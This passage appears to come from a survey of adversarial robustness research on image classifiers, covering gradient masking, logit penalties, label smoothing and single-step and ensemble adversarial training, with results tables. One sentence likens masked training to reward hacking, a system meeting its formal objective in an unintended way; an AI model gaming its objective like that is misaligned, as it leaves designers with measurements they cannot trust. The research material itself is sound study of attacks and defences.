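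They first plotted the cross-entropy loss around individual images along two random directions. For the penalised networks, the surface often had many local peaks. An attack that climbs from one starting point can stop at a low peak where the network still gives the right answer, even though a higher peak within the perturbation budget would fool it.

Mosbach and colleagues therefore ran a grid search over the step size and the number of steps. On MNIST, 200 steps of 50/255 worked much better than the usual 40 steps of 2.55/255. They then repeated the attack from up to 10,000 random starts, or up to two million gradient computations per image. On CIFAR-10, they increased the attack from 10 steps of 2/255 to 400 steps of 4/255, with up to 100 restarts. The table gives robust accuracy at ε = 0.3 on MNIST and at ε = 16/255, twice the usual budget, on CIFAR-10.

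| Network | Usual PGD | Tuned PGD, one start | Tuned PGD, many restarts | SPSA, one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% | 44.8% |
| MNIST, logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% | 54.1% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% | 92.9% |
| CIFAR-10, clean logit pairing | 2.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| CIFAR-10, logit squeezing | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
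| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% | 11.8% |

The adversarially trained MNIST network serves as a control for the number of attempts. Restarts lowered its accuracy by less than five percentage points, compared with 34 for logit squeezing, so 10,000 attempts are not enough to break every network. On CIFAR-10, logit squeezing did better than adversarial training under the usual PGD but worse under the stronger attack.

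The distribution of the loss over the 10,000 runs shows that restarts mattered because, for some images, only runs from favourable starting points reached a loss above −ln(0.1), about 2.3. Above this value, the correct class has a probability below one tenth, so at least one of the other nine digits must have a higher probability.

SPSA, the attack in the last column, uses no gradients from the network and instead estimates the slope by comparing the loss at random nearby points. After a single run, about half the images still appeared robust on the MNIST networks, because an attack that climbs an estimated slope can get stuck on the same local peaks. SPSA lowered accuracy on the two penalised MNIST networks by 17 or 18 points more than the usual PGD did, but by only two points more on the adversarially trained one. An evaluator who compared the two attacks would have had reason to suspect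 the penalised networks, but would still have overestimated their robustness roughly tenfold.

This is gradient masking that the networks learned in training. Adversarial examples existed for nearly every image, but attacks that followed the gradient from a typical starting point often missed them.

Adversarial logit pairing kept more accuracy in the same tests. On MNIST it kept 88.9% even when the rest of the loss did not include adversarial training, about the same as adversarial training alone. On CIFAR-10 it kept 10.7%, a few points more than adversarial training. But the accuracy of a released network that Kannan and colleagues had fine-tuned on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, fell from 31.8% to 3.6%. Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether the small gains elsewhere were real or came from a distorted loss surface.

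Summers and Dinneen (2019) found in *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* that adding logit squeezing to adversarial training reproduced slightly more than half of the gain from adversarial logit pairing. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) traces occasional overestimates of robustness in TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, to a term that, like adversarial logit pairing, compares a network's outputs on original and adversarial images.

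### The proposal to replace adversarial training

Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, made a stronger claim for the combination of noise and penalties. They argued that it could match or beat adversarial training on some datasets without using any adversarial examples. Besides logit squeezing they used label smoothing, an older technique for preventing overconfidence. It replaces the target of 100% for the correct class with

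$$y_{\text{smooth}} = (1-\alpha)\,y + \frac{\alpha}{N}$$

where y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and N is the number of classes. With ten classes and α = 0.95, one of their settings, the network should give the correct class a probability of only 14.5% and each of the others 9.5%.

Their argument starts from an estimate of the smallest change that fools a network. Let z_y be the logit of the correct class and z_k that of another class. If the logits are roughly linear near the image, a change δ fools the network when

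$$z_y + \delta\cdot\nabla z_y < z_k + \delta\cdot\nabla z_k$$

which is the same as

$$z_y - z_k < \delta\cdot(\nabla z_k - \nabla z_y)$$

Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker makes the right-hand side as large as possible by changing every input value by the full ε, in the direction given by the sign of ∇z_k − ∇z_y. The right-hand side then equals ε times the sum of the absolute values of that difference. The smallest successful budget is therefore

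$$\varepsilon_L = \frac{z_y - z_k}{\|\nabla z_y - \nabla z_k\|_1}$$

The numerator is the logit gap and the denominator is the gradient gap. A designer can increase ε_L by widening the logit gap, shrinking the gradients, or aligning them so that lowering one logit also lowers the other. Shafahi and colleagues found that adversarial training reduces both gaps, but the gradient gap much more. They asked whether reducing the logits directly would also reduce the gradients. On MNIST, label smoothing alone did not help, because the logit gap shrank as well. Adding Gaussian noise sharply reduced the gradient gap and increased ε_L.

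The estimate predicts one-step attacks on CIFAR-10 well. For an adversarially trained network, it implies that 54.97% of images survive a budget of 8/255. In tests, 56.22% survived FGSM, but 45.84% survived twenty steps of PGD. The formula uses only the gradients at the original image, so it also gives a high value when the loss is flat there but rises steeply a little further away. We would therefore expect both real robustness and masked gradients to increase ε_L.

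### Noise without a penalty under white-box and transfer attacks

Shafahi and colleagues also trained MNIST networks with Gaussian noise but no penalty. The table shows the networks' accuracy at ε = 0.3 under 40 steps of white-box PGD, with either the cross-entropy loss or a loss based on logit differences, and under PGD examples transferred from an undefended network.

| σ | White-box, cross-entropy | White-box, logit difference | Transferred PGD |
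|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.90% | 1.06% | 80.67% |
| 0.5 | 11.75% | 19.64% | 89.71% |
| 0.7 | 13.68% | 22.95% | 89.14% |
| 1.0 | 1.85% | 9.33% | 83.09% |

The networks' own gradients led to adversarial examples for most images, while the undefended network's examples usually failed, so someone who saw only the last column might think the noise had worked. The gap between the columns is large, but it is the opposite of the warning sign of masking, which is a transfer attack that beats a white-box one.

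The transferred examples were strong enough to fool a network trained with label smoothing (α = 0.2) and no noise, whose accuracy fell to 29.33%. Most likely, training on noise changes which directions fool the network, so it no longer shares many of the undefended network's mistakes but has others of its own. This agrees with Carlini and Wagner's finding that noise moves the nearest adversarial example only slightly further away.

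With a penalty added, white-box accuracy rose to between 70% and 80% in most of the longer MNIST runs, but there is little reason to trust these figures. With σ = 0.5 and a squeezing weight of 0.5, Shafahi and colleagues measured 72.44% under 40 steps of PGD. Mosbach and colleagues had measured 70.6% on a very similar network with the same number of steps, but accuracy fell to 5.0% when they used larger steps and restarts.

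### The CIFAR-10 network under longer attacks

The strongest evidence for the proposal came from CIFAR-10. Shafahi and colleagues trained a network with logit squeezing and noise of σ = 30/255. It correctly classified 90.49% of unaltered images and 52.30% of images perturbed by 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. The adversarially trained network they used for comparison scored 87.25% and 45.84%.

They then strengthened the attack, which lowered the figure from 52.30% to 49.86% with nine random restarts at 20 steps, and to 40.94% with 1,000 steps from a single start. The long attack also replaced the cross-entropy loss with the logit-difference loss, which had already given 49.73% at 20 steps. The additional steps therefore account for almost nine points of the fall to 40.94%, and the change of loss for about two and a half. Shafahi and colleagues conceded that their network was less robust than the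 adversarially trained one against such long attacks, but still preferred it for its training speed, its accuracy on unaltered images and its resistance to transfer attacks.

They denied that the network was masking its gradients. They plotted the loss around eight images along two random directions and found smooth surfaces. They also wrote that more PGD steps did not "substantially affect accuracy", which is hard to reconcile with a fall of nine points. The plots are weak evidence because random directions, like Gaussian noise, mostly miss the direction an attacker would choose. A second set of plots, along the gradient at the image and one random direction, showed the loss changing mainly along the gradient. The gradient at the image was therefore useful, but there could still be local peaks further along the attack.

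They also ran the attack with no limit on the size of the perturbation, and accuracy fell to zero at ε = 255/255, as expected. This shows that the gradients were not useless, but not whether the attack missed adversarial examples within ε = 8/255.

Accuracy fell by 0.64 points between 400 and 1,000 steps, so a longer run from the same start would probably have changed little. But the long attack had only one start, and the restarts had only 20 steps each. Shafahi and colleagues did not report the combination of larger steps, longer runs and many restarts that had broken the MNIST networks, so the 40.94% is a loose upper bound.

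### Label smoothing without noise

Later researchers mostly tested label smoothing on its own, where the apparent robustness is even more striking. In *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* (2019), Goibert claimed that it improved robustness on several datasets, based on tests with FGSM, the Carlini–Wagner attack and two other gradient-based attacks. Summers and Dinneen trained a CIFAR-10 network on unaltered images with smoothed labels and measured 34.4% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD. Accuracy was only 7.2% with 1,000 steps and 8.9% with SPSA, while an adversarially trained network stayed at about 45% in all three tests. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the label-smoothed network kept only 0.2% accuracy under 20 steps. Summers and Dinneen called the mechanism by which smoothing hinders the attack "elusive".

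Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, used a larger network and α = 0.9. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 depended almost entirely on the attack:

| Attack on the label-smoothed network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| FGSM | 67.17% |
| PGD, 20 steps, cross-entropy loss | 74.83% |
| PGD, 20 steps, logit-difference loss | 74.10% |
| AutoAttack's PGD variant with the cross-entropy loss | 6.86% |
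| PGD transferred from an undefended network | 8.15% |
| ODI, 20 restarts | 0.15% |

ODI is a version of PGD that chooses its starting points so that the logits differ widely between them. Two of the five warning signs appear in the table, where FGSM was more effective than 20 steps of PGD, and a transfer attack was far more effective than either. Networks trained on noise alone show the opposite pattern. The transfer result may depend on the network, since Summers and Dinneen's label-smoothed network kept 66.7% accuracy against adversarial examples made on an undefended network.

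Fu and colleagues explain at least why the logits end up close together. The smoothed loss is lowest when the network's probabilities equal the targets, which happens when the logit gap is the logarithm of their ratio. For α = 0.9 and ten classes the targets are 0.19 and 0.09, so the ideal gap is

$$\ln\frac{0.19}{0.09} \approx 0.75$$

In Fu and colleagues' experiments, an ordinary network's logits ranged from about −5 to 15, and the smoothed network's from −0.08 to 0.7. A small gap between logits should make a network easier to fool unless the gradients shrink too, and Fu and colleagues say they have not found out why smoothing has this effect. The two PGD rows rule out one explanation, that the cross-entropy gradient is too small to use, because PGD with the logit-difference loss failed just as badly.

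*Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) gives a more specific explanation. An attacker who uses the logit-difference loss tries both to raise the highest wrong logit and to lower the correct one. If the gradients of these two terms point in opposite directions and one is much larger, the attack follows the larger, even where the smaller would lead to an adversarial example. Label smoothing trains the network to give all the wrong classes the same logit, which Ma and colleagues think weakens the gradients of those classes. When they added label smoothing to a network's training, their measure of the imbalance rose.

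For the first 20 steps, their attack targets only one of the two aims, alternating between them from one restart to the next, and then it returns to the full loss. On a label-smoothed CIFAR-10 network trained on unaltered images, accuracy was 10.86% under ordinary PGD and 0% under this attack. On an adversarially trained network, smoothing seemed to raise accuracy under PGD by almost six points, from 45.32% to 51.15%, but this gain was a measurement error, since accuracy under the new attack was 44.70% without smoothing and 44.54% with it. Fu and colleagues, commenting on an early version of the work, thought that imbalance was too sweeping an explanation.

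Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Guidance Through Surrogate*, produced gradient masking deliberately. They trained a network on FGSM examples that started from large random noise, and accuracy under 20 steps of PGD rose from 0% to about 75% as they increased the label smoothing. The effect was much smaller when they trained on ten-step attacks instead. They attribute the masking to smoothed labels making every logit's gradient weaker during training. This explanation cannot be right as stated, because the derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits add up to zero with hard or smoothed labels, so smoothing cannot lower all of them.

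*Be Careful What You Smooth For* (2023), however, reports that negative smoothing, which sets the correct class's target above 100%, lowers the success of untargeted attacks even more than ordinary smoothing does. The paper interprets this as a gain in robustness, but masking is at least as likely an explanation, because negative smoothing makes a network more confident, and very confident networks can have cross-entropy gradients too small for an attacker to use.

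ODI and the attack by Ma and colleagues left practically no accuracy in networks trained with label smoothing on unaltered images. Why ordinary PGD fails so badly against these networks is only partly understood. The 40.94% accuracy of Shafahi and colleagues' network is a separate question, because that network combined logit squeezing with noise. Some of that accuracy may reflect real robustness, since noise alone moves the decision boundary a little, but none of these later tests covers the combination on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

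Penalties on the logits are still in use. *Neural Uncertainty Principle* (2026) reports that networks trained on partly masked images resisted attacks on the cross-entropy loss but had almost no accuracy under AutoAttack's PGD variant with the logit-ratio loss. Adding a penalty on the variance of the logits and a term that keeps the outputs for masked and unmasked images consistent raised that accuracy substantially, with much less training time than adversarial training. The penalty closely resembles clean logit pairing, so the gain needs testing against attacks with larger steps and many restarts before it can be counted as robustness.

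## Training on single-step adversarial examples

Random noise rarely points towards the decision boundary. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore trained on the perturbation that the gradient picks out, giving each image and its FGSM version equal weight in the loss:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,L(\theta, x, y) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,L\big(\theta,\ x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)),\ y\big)$$

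Adversarial training cut the error on FGSM examples to 17.9%. It also lowered the error on unaltered MNIST digits from 0.94% to 0.84%, and to 0.78% in a larger network.

The trained network misclassified 19.6% of FGSM examples computed on an undefended network, slightly more than the 17.9% it misclassified when the examples were computed from its own gradients. This may be a sign of gradient masking, but the difference is small, and Goodfellow and colleagues took the figures to mean that the trained network was more robust than the undefended one.

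### FGSM training on ImageNet

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, applied the method to ImageNet, training Inception v3 on 50 machines. In each batch of 32 images, they replaced 16 with adversarial versions and gave these less weight in the loss than the clean ones. They drew ε at random for each image, up to 16 of the 255 brightness steps, because a network trained with a single ε became robust only to perturbations of that size.

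For the final runs they used a variant of FGSM called Step-LL. It takes one step towards the class that the network considers least likely:

$$x' = x - \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y_{LL})\big)$$

Here y_LL is the class with the lowest predicted probability. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) explains why this class is the target. On ImageNet, an attack designed only to avoid the correct label may produce a trivial mistake, such as confusing one breed of sled dog with another, whereas the least likely class is usually quite different from the correct one.

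The table gives accuracy at ε = 16/255. The iterative attacks take 20 steps of one brightness step each.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Step-LL training |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| Step-LL | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| Iterative FGSM | 25.9% | 23.2% |
| Iterative Step-LL | 0.7% | 1.5% |

Kurakin and colleagues reported that training on Step-LL examples almost closed the accuracy gap between clean and perturbed images, but only for single-step attacks. They gained nothing from training on iterative examples and suggested that much larger networks might be necessary. Training with random noise of similar size did not help either. It gave about 32% accuracy under FGSM, compared with 37% for a network trained only on clean images.

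They still saw some protection against attackers who lack the weights. Of the FGSM examples that fooled one Inception v3 network, 56% to 58% also fooled a second copy trained separately, compared with only 13% to 15% of iterative Step-LL examples. The iterative attacks that defeated the adversarially trained network therefore transferred poorly, and the network appeared to resist the single-step attacks that transferred well. However, the evidence for that resistance came from white-box tests with single-step attacks, which turned out to be misleading.

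### Label leaking

When Kurakin and colleagues trained a network with ordinary FGSM, it correctly classified 88.7% of FGSM images at ε = 8/255 but only 76.6% of clean images. They called this effect label leaking. A label has leaked when the network correctly classifies an adversarial example computed with the true label but misclassifies one computed without it.

Kurakin and colleagues attribute this effect to the way FGSM uses the true label to choose the perturbation. The perturbation is so simple and predictable that the network can learn to recognise it and infer the label from it. The effect disappeared when they trained and tested with Step-LL, which never uses the true label. It also disappeared when they attacked iteratively, presumably because the changes were more varied. Goodfellow and colleagues' MNIST network leaked labels too, but only 79 out of 10,000 at ε = 0.3, too few to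 notice among the errors that the attack caused. Kurakin and colleagues recommend using the network's predicted label, rather than the true label, when measuring robustness with FGSM.

An early version of *Ensemble Adversarial Training* describes an MNIST network that Tramèr and colleagues trained on FGSM examples and then attacked using FGSM with ε = 1. This attack replaces the digit entirely with the sign of the gradient, yet the network still classified 43% of the resulting images correctly. Its gradients often traced the outline of the digit.

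Generating adversarial training examples without the true label does not always prevent the effect. Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017), in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 with Step-LL. The network had never trained on FGSM examples, yet its accuracy was higher under FGSM at 16/255 (95.2%) than on clean images (92.3%).

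Na and colleagues looked for the cause in the loss surface. In a smaller network trained the same way, they compared the gradient at a clean image with the gradient at its FGSM version. For perturbations of between one and three brightness steps, the correlation was slightly negative, which means that moving further in the original direction lowers the loss. On this account, label leaking occurs because the loss surface bends close to the image, so a single long step overshoots the points where the loss is higher. The two explanations are compatible, but the second also implies that the attack should fail in ways unrelated to labels.

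### Two kinds of minimum

Tramèr and colleagues put their argument about robust and masked networks into formulas. Write x_F for the FGSM version of an image. In a robust network,

$$L(\theta, x_F, y) \approx \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx 0$$

In a masked network, at what they call a degenerate minimum of the training loss,

$$L(\theta, x_F, y) \ll \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

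A one-dimensional example shows how FGSM can miss the worst point. Suppose the input is a single number, the original value is 0, and ε = 1, so the attacker may choose any value from −1 to 1. The loss follows straight lines between four points:

| Input | −1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.2 |

At 0 the loss is 0.1 and its slope is (0.15 − 0.05)/0.2 = 0.5. Because the slope is positive, FGSM moves the input to 1, where the loss is 0.2. The true maximum is 2.0, at −1. If this is a cross-entropy loss, the network gives the correct label a probability of 82% at 1 and 14% at −1. Training on FGSM examples would use the loss of 0.2 for this input and do little to reduce the loss at −1.

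The gradient at 0 is large, about nine times as steep as the line from 0.1 to 1. It correctly describes the loss between −0.1 and 0.1 but gives no information about the loss further away, where a step of size 1 ends.

Each gradient descent update only lowers the loss at the current FGSM points and does not directly optimise for such a shape. As Goodfellow and colleagues point out, the derivative of the sign function is zero or undefined everywhere, so the updates cannot account for how the attack will change with the weights. Plausibly, training sometimes reaches weights for which the FGSM points are harmless, and later updates then change those weights little. Tramèr and colleagues compare the result to reward hacking, in which a system satisfies its formal objective in a way the designer did not intend.

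### A random step before the gradient step

If the misleading gradient is confined to a small region around the image, an attacker can leave that region before computing it. Tramèr and colleagues' attack, R+FGSM, first moves every input value up or down at random by α, and then spends the rest of the budget on a gradient step:

$$x' = x + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(z), \quad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

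$$x'' = x' + (\varepsilon - \alpha)\cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{x'} L(\theta, x', y)\big)$$

In the one-dimensional example with α = 0.5, the random step leads to −0.5 or 0.5 with equal probability. At −0.5 the loss slopes down to the right, so the gradient step goes left to −1, where the loss reaches its maximum of 2.0. At 0.5 the gradient step goes right to 1, where the loss is again 0.2. The attack therefore finds the worst point half the time with only one gradient computation. An iterative attack that starts at exactly 0 and takes many small gradient steps would always end at 1. However, images have thousands of dimensions, which give an iterative attack many ways around a small region where the gradient is misleading. This is probably why it did so well on ImageNet.

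Tramèr and colleagues tested Kurakin and colleagues' Inception v3 network on 10,000 ImageNet images with ε = 16/256. Its error rate was 26.6% under white-box Step-LL and 36.3% on Step-LL examples computed on a different, undefended network, Inception v4. Adding a random first step (α = ε/2) to the white-box attack raised the error rate to 64.8%. The table compares error rates for two network designs.

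| Network | Step-LL | Random step, then Step-LL | Two Step-LL steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, undefended | 69.6% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
| Inception v3, Step-LL training | 26.6% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2, undefended | 50.7% | 56.3% | 69.9% |
| Inception ResNet v2, Step-LL training | 21.4% | 37.5% | 41.6% |

The random step strengthened the attack on every network, but by far the most on the adversarially trained Inception v3. On that network alone, it also beat an attack with two gradient steps, so a random direction was a better first step than the network's own gradient. The shorter gradient step that follows does not explain the advantage, because in early experiments FGSM with the budget reduced to ε − α was weaker than full-budget FGSM on all networks.

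Both Inception v3 networks misclassify 22.0% of clean images, so the error that each attack adds can be compared directly. White-box Step-LL added 47.6 percentage points of error to the undefended network and only 4.6 to the adversarially trained one, a reduction of 90%. For examples transferred from Inception v4, the added error fell from 21.8 to 14.3 points, about a third. With the random first step, it fell from 58.0 to 42.8 points, about a quarter. Step-LL training therefore gave some protection against single-step attacks, but much less than the white-box Step-LL test suggested, and almost none against iterative attacks.

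### Evidence from the loss surface

To examine the gradients, Tramèr and colleagues also compared the loss reached by Step-LL with the loss reached by an iterative attack. On 1,000 test images, Step-LL reached on average 19% of the iterative attack's loss on the undefended Inception v3 and 7% on the adversarially trained network.

They then compared the directions of single-step and multi-step perturbations. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, fell from 0.13 to 0.02 after training. Two random directions in Inception v3's input space typically have a cosine of only about 0.002, because its images are 299 by 299 pixels in three colours. The trained network's gradient therefore still contained some information about the stronger attack, though far less than before.

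A flat loss would be another possible explanation, but the average length of the gradient rose from 0.10 to 0.17. Plots of the loss around individual images also show it rising steeply along the network's own gradient close to the image. Further out, the loss hardly changed in that direction, while following another network's gradient led to an adversarial example. The loss in the one-dimensional example has the same shape.

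The perturbations computed on the trained network were also weaker against other networks. On Inception v4, examples from the undefended Inception v3 caused an error rate of 39.2%, while examples from the trained version caused 31.1%. If the trained network had only learned to resist strong FGSM perturbations, those perturbations should still have worked against other networks. Their weakness there indicates that training had made FGSM worse at finding effective perturbations.

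Another test searched directions close to the gradient for up to 100 mutually perpendicular ones that each led to an adversarial example. At ε of 10 or more, the trained network had none for about 80% of images and at least 90 for most of the rest. One would expect to find none if the gradient no longer pointed towards the adversarial examples that iterative attacks could still find.

On MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues trained one network design on FGSM examples with and without a layer that drops a random fifth of the pixels during training. With the layer, white-box FGSM caused an error rate of 11.6%, more than any of the transferred attacks, and adding a random step before FGSM made no difference. Without the layer, the error rate was only 4.3% under white-box FGSM, but 17.9% on transferred examples and 40.6% when a random step came before FGSM. Tramèr and colleagues believe dropping pixels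 made the training perturbations more varied. The layer barely helped the other three designs, and the team left it out on ImageNet because earlier work had found that it lowers accuracy there.

### When the masking begins

Vivek and Babu (2020), in *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training*, tracked a CIFAR-10 network during FGSM training. After 4,000 updates, FGSM and PGD raised its loss by similar amounts, so a single step still approximated the inner maximum well. After about 8,000 updates, the network's logits for FGSM and iterative examples began to diverge. By 60,000 updates, PGD produced a far higher loss than FGSM, and the loss surface curved sharply near the image. When this change happens suddenly, researchers call it catastrophic overfitting.

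Vivek and Babu then used the divergence as a penalty. For one image in each batch, they computed an FGSM example and an iterative one, and added the squared distance between their logits to the training loss. A network that masks its gradients gives different outputs for the two, so the penalty makes it harder to reach a low loss by masking. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255 rose from 0.01% to 46.81%, close to the 47.92% from training on PGD examples.

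The extra iterative example does not explain the gain. When the penalty was removed but that example was kept in a control experiment on MNIST, accuracy under 100 steps of PGD fell from 88.76% to 0.97%. With the penalty, accuracy levelled off as the number of PGD steps increased, and the Carlini–Wagner attack needed changes of nearly the same average length as against the PGD-trained network (0.84 compared with 0.88). These results make it much more likely that masking prevented FGSM training from producing robust networks.

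### Ensemble adversarial training

The degenerate minimum exists because the same weights determine both how the network classifies an attacked image and how strong the attack is. Tramèr and colleagues used ensemble adversarial training, which takes many of the perturbations from other, fixed networks. The network being trained cannot weaken these perturbations, so it can lower its loss on them only by classifying the perturbed images correctly.

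*Ensemble Adversarial Training: Attacks and Defenses* reports training three ImageNet networks with adversarial examples taken partly from other, fixed networks. Two were Inception v3 networks, one trained with two fixed networks and the other with three, and the third was an Inception ResNet v2 trained with two. Step-LL examples replaced half of each batch, and their source was picked at random for every batch from the fixed networks and the network in training, so the network's own perturbations still made up a third or a quarter of the adversarial examples. Training took longer to converge, about 280 passes through the data for the Inception v3 networks instead of 187, although computing the fixed networks' gradients in advance could save time.

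A result from domain adaptation, the study of models that meet different data in use than in training, gives this method some theoretical support. If a network has been trained on examples from several fixed attacks, then with high probability its risk under a new attack satisfies

$$R_{\text{new}} \le \hat{R}_{\text{train}} + \text{disc} + r_N$$

The first term on the right is the average loss on the training attacks, and r_N shrinks to zero as the number of examples grows. The discrepancy, disc, measures how differently pairs of networks behave under the new attack and under the training attacks. It is small if networks rank in much the same order under both. Nobody can calculate it for an attack that does not exist yet, so the bound gives little information about a much stronger future attack.

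Tramèr and colleagues tested the networks with five kinds of attack computed on other networks that were not used in training. The table gives error rates at ε = 16/256, with the highest error rate from any transfer attack in the last column.

| Network | Clean | White-box Step-LL | Worst transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, undefended | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3, Step-LL training | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
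| Inception v3, two fixed networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3, three fixed networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, undefended | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, Step-LL training | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2, two fixed networks | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

Ensemble training lowered the error under transfer attacks and raised it under white-box Step-LL. The white-box error rose partly because the gradients became more useful to the attack and partly because the networks trained on fewer of their own perturbations. With three fixed networks, white-box Step-LL again caused more errors than the transfer attacks, as expected of an attack that uses the network's own gradients. Adding the third fixed network improved resistance to transfer attacks by only 0.6 points, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the main benefit came from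 separating the attack from the network in training, with variety contributing much less.

Other measurements also indicate less masking. Step-LL's loss, as a share of the iterative attack's, rose from 7% to 13% with two fixed networks and to 18% with three, close to the undefended network's 19%. Two gradient steps again did more damage than a random step followed by one gradient step. The number of images with many adversarial directions also fell. If the search for these directions were reliable, a network could not achieve this just by distorting its gradient at the original image. But the search relies on gradients, so this is the weakest of the three pieces of evidence.

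### White-box attacks on ensemble-trained networks

The networks had less gradient masking, but they were still not robust to attackers who have the weights. Tramèr and colleagues report that iterative attacks and the random-step attack caused about as many errors on these networks as on the one trained with Step-LL alone. Because Tramèr and colleagues had claimed robustness only against black-box attackers, Athalye and colleagues left the method out of their study of white-box defences.

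Vivek and Babu compared the methods on CIFAR-10, with three ensemble-trained networks that differed in their fixed sources. Accuracies are for ε = 8/255, and the last column gives the mean ℓ2 length of the changes that the Carlini–Wagner attack needed.

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps | Mean ℓ2 change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.75% | 28.16% | 0.00% | 0.12 |
| FGSM | 94.04% | 98.54% | 0.01% | 0.10 |
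| Ensemble, range of three | 92.75–93.11% | 59.56–63.40% | 0.85–7.11% | 0.61–0.70 |
| PGD | 86.30% | 53.96% | 47.92% | 0.88 |

The apparent robustness from FGSM training came almost entirely from masked gradients. The network classified FGSM examples more accurately than clean images, but its nearest adversarial examples were no further away than those of an undefended network. Its accuracy was also lower on examples transferred from two other networks (between 76% and 87%) than on its own FGSM examples.

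With the ensemble-trained networks, by contrast, the attack needed changes five or six times as long as with the undefended network, so training had apparently moved the decision boundary considerably. Some remaining masking could have inflated those lengths. Even if the lengths were accurate, the gain was too small to protect against a perturbation budget of 8/255, under which PGD still fooled the networks on more than 92% of images. Ensemble training produced no comparable gain on MNIST, where the mean length was 1.68 for ordinary training, 1.84 to 1.88 for ensemble training and 3.69 for PGD training.

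### The 2017 competition and stronger transfer attacks

A public competition, described by Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, tested the black-box claim. The research group Google Brain invited teams to submit attacks and defences for ImageNet-style pictures. The organisers ran every attack on images the teams had not seen, then ran every defence on all the resulting images. Kurakin and colleagues argue that such a contest tests defences better than a designer's own evaluation because independent attackers have an incentive to win.

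Tramèr and colleagues' ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 came first among 70 submissions in the first development round. Its accuracy was 97.9% on clean images and averaged 95.3% over all attacks, compared with 89.9% for the runner-up. The organisers had deliberately chosen easy images, so these figures are not comparable with the error rates above.

After that round, Tramèr and colleagues released the network, and most of the leading teams built on it. The winner was a denoiser, a network that cleans an image before classification. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017) explains that the winning entry averaged the logits of four networks, two of which came from ensemble adversarial training. Its mean accuracy across the submitted attacks was 95.3%, but one attack reduced it to 11.8%. The entry with the highest worst-case accuracy,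 53.6%, randomly altered each image before passing it to Tramèr and colleagues' network.

The attackers used the released networks too. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) describes the method that won both attack tracks. At each step, the method adds the new gradient to a running total of the earlier ones and moves the input along the sign of that total, which makes the perturbation depend less on the details of one network. For the untargeted track, the team attacked eight networks at once, including all three that Tramèr and colleagues had trained with the ensemble method.

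Na and colleagues had already found that the choice of source network matters on CIFAR-10. They attacked an ensemble-trained network with iterative FGSM examples at 16/255. Its accuracy was 77.9% when the examples came from an undefended network, but 55.8% when they came from another ensemble-trained network. An attacker who knows the defence can train such a network without seeing the target's weights. Tramèr and colleagues found no such weakness when they transferred examples between their two ensemble-trained Inception v3 networks, so the size of the weakness may depend on the dataset, the design or the attack.

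Stronger transfer attacks followed. In a note added to their paper in 2020, Tramèr and colleagues report that the strongest, by Wu and colleagues, reduced the accuracy of the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 to 22% at ε = 16/255. The strongest transfer attack in the original tests had reduced accuracy only to 73%. The newer attack computes gradients in a way that favours the shortcuts between layers in residual networks, and its examples transfer much better.

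The fall from 73% to 22% occurred because the first attacks transferred too poorly to find the model's weaknesses. Gradient masking does not explain it, since transfer attacks never use the target's gradients. The competition organisers wrote that ensemble training could largely overcome gradient masking. The measurements on ImageNet agree, although two of the organisers, Kurakin and Goodfellow, were also among the method's inventors. The remaining problem was insufficient robustness. According to the 2020 note, multi-step adversarial training has since replaced the method on ImageNet.

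### Cascade adversarial training

Na and colleagues also took perturbations from a fixed network, but theirs had already been adversarially trained, and they attacked it iteratively. They had found that iterative examples transfer well between networks trained in the same way. A 20-layer network trained on Step-LL was 55.8% accurate at 16/255 on examples from an undefended network, but only 28.5% accurate on examples from a second Step-LL-trained network. They therefore reasoned that a new network should learn from attacks on an already defended one.

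Cascade adversarial training first trains one network on single-step examples and computes iterative FGSM examples on it. A second network, started from the first network's initial weights, then trains on those stored examples and on Step-LL examples computed on itself during training. Na and colleagues combined this with a penalty on the distance between the network's representations of a clean image and its adversarial version, taken just before the final probabilities. The penalty resembles adversarial logit pairing.

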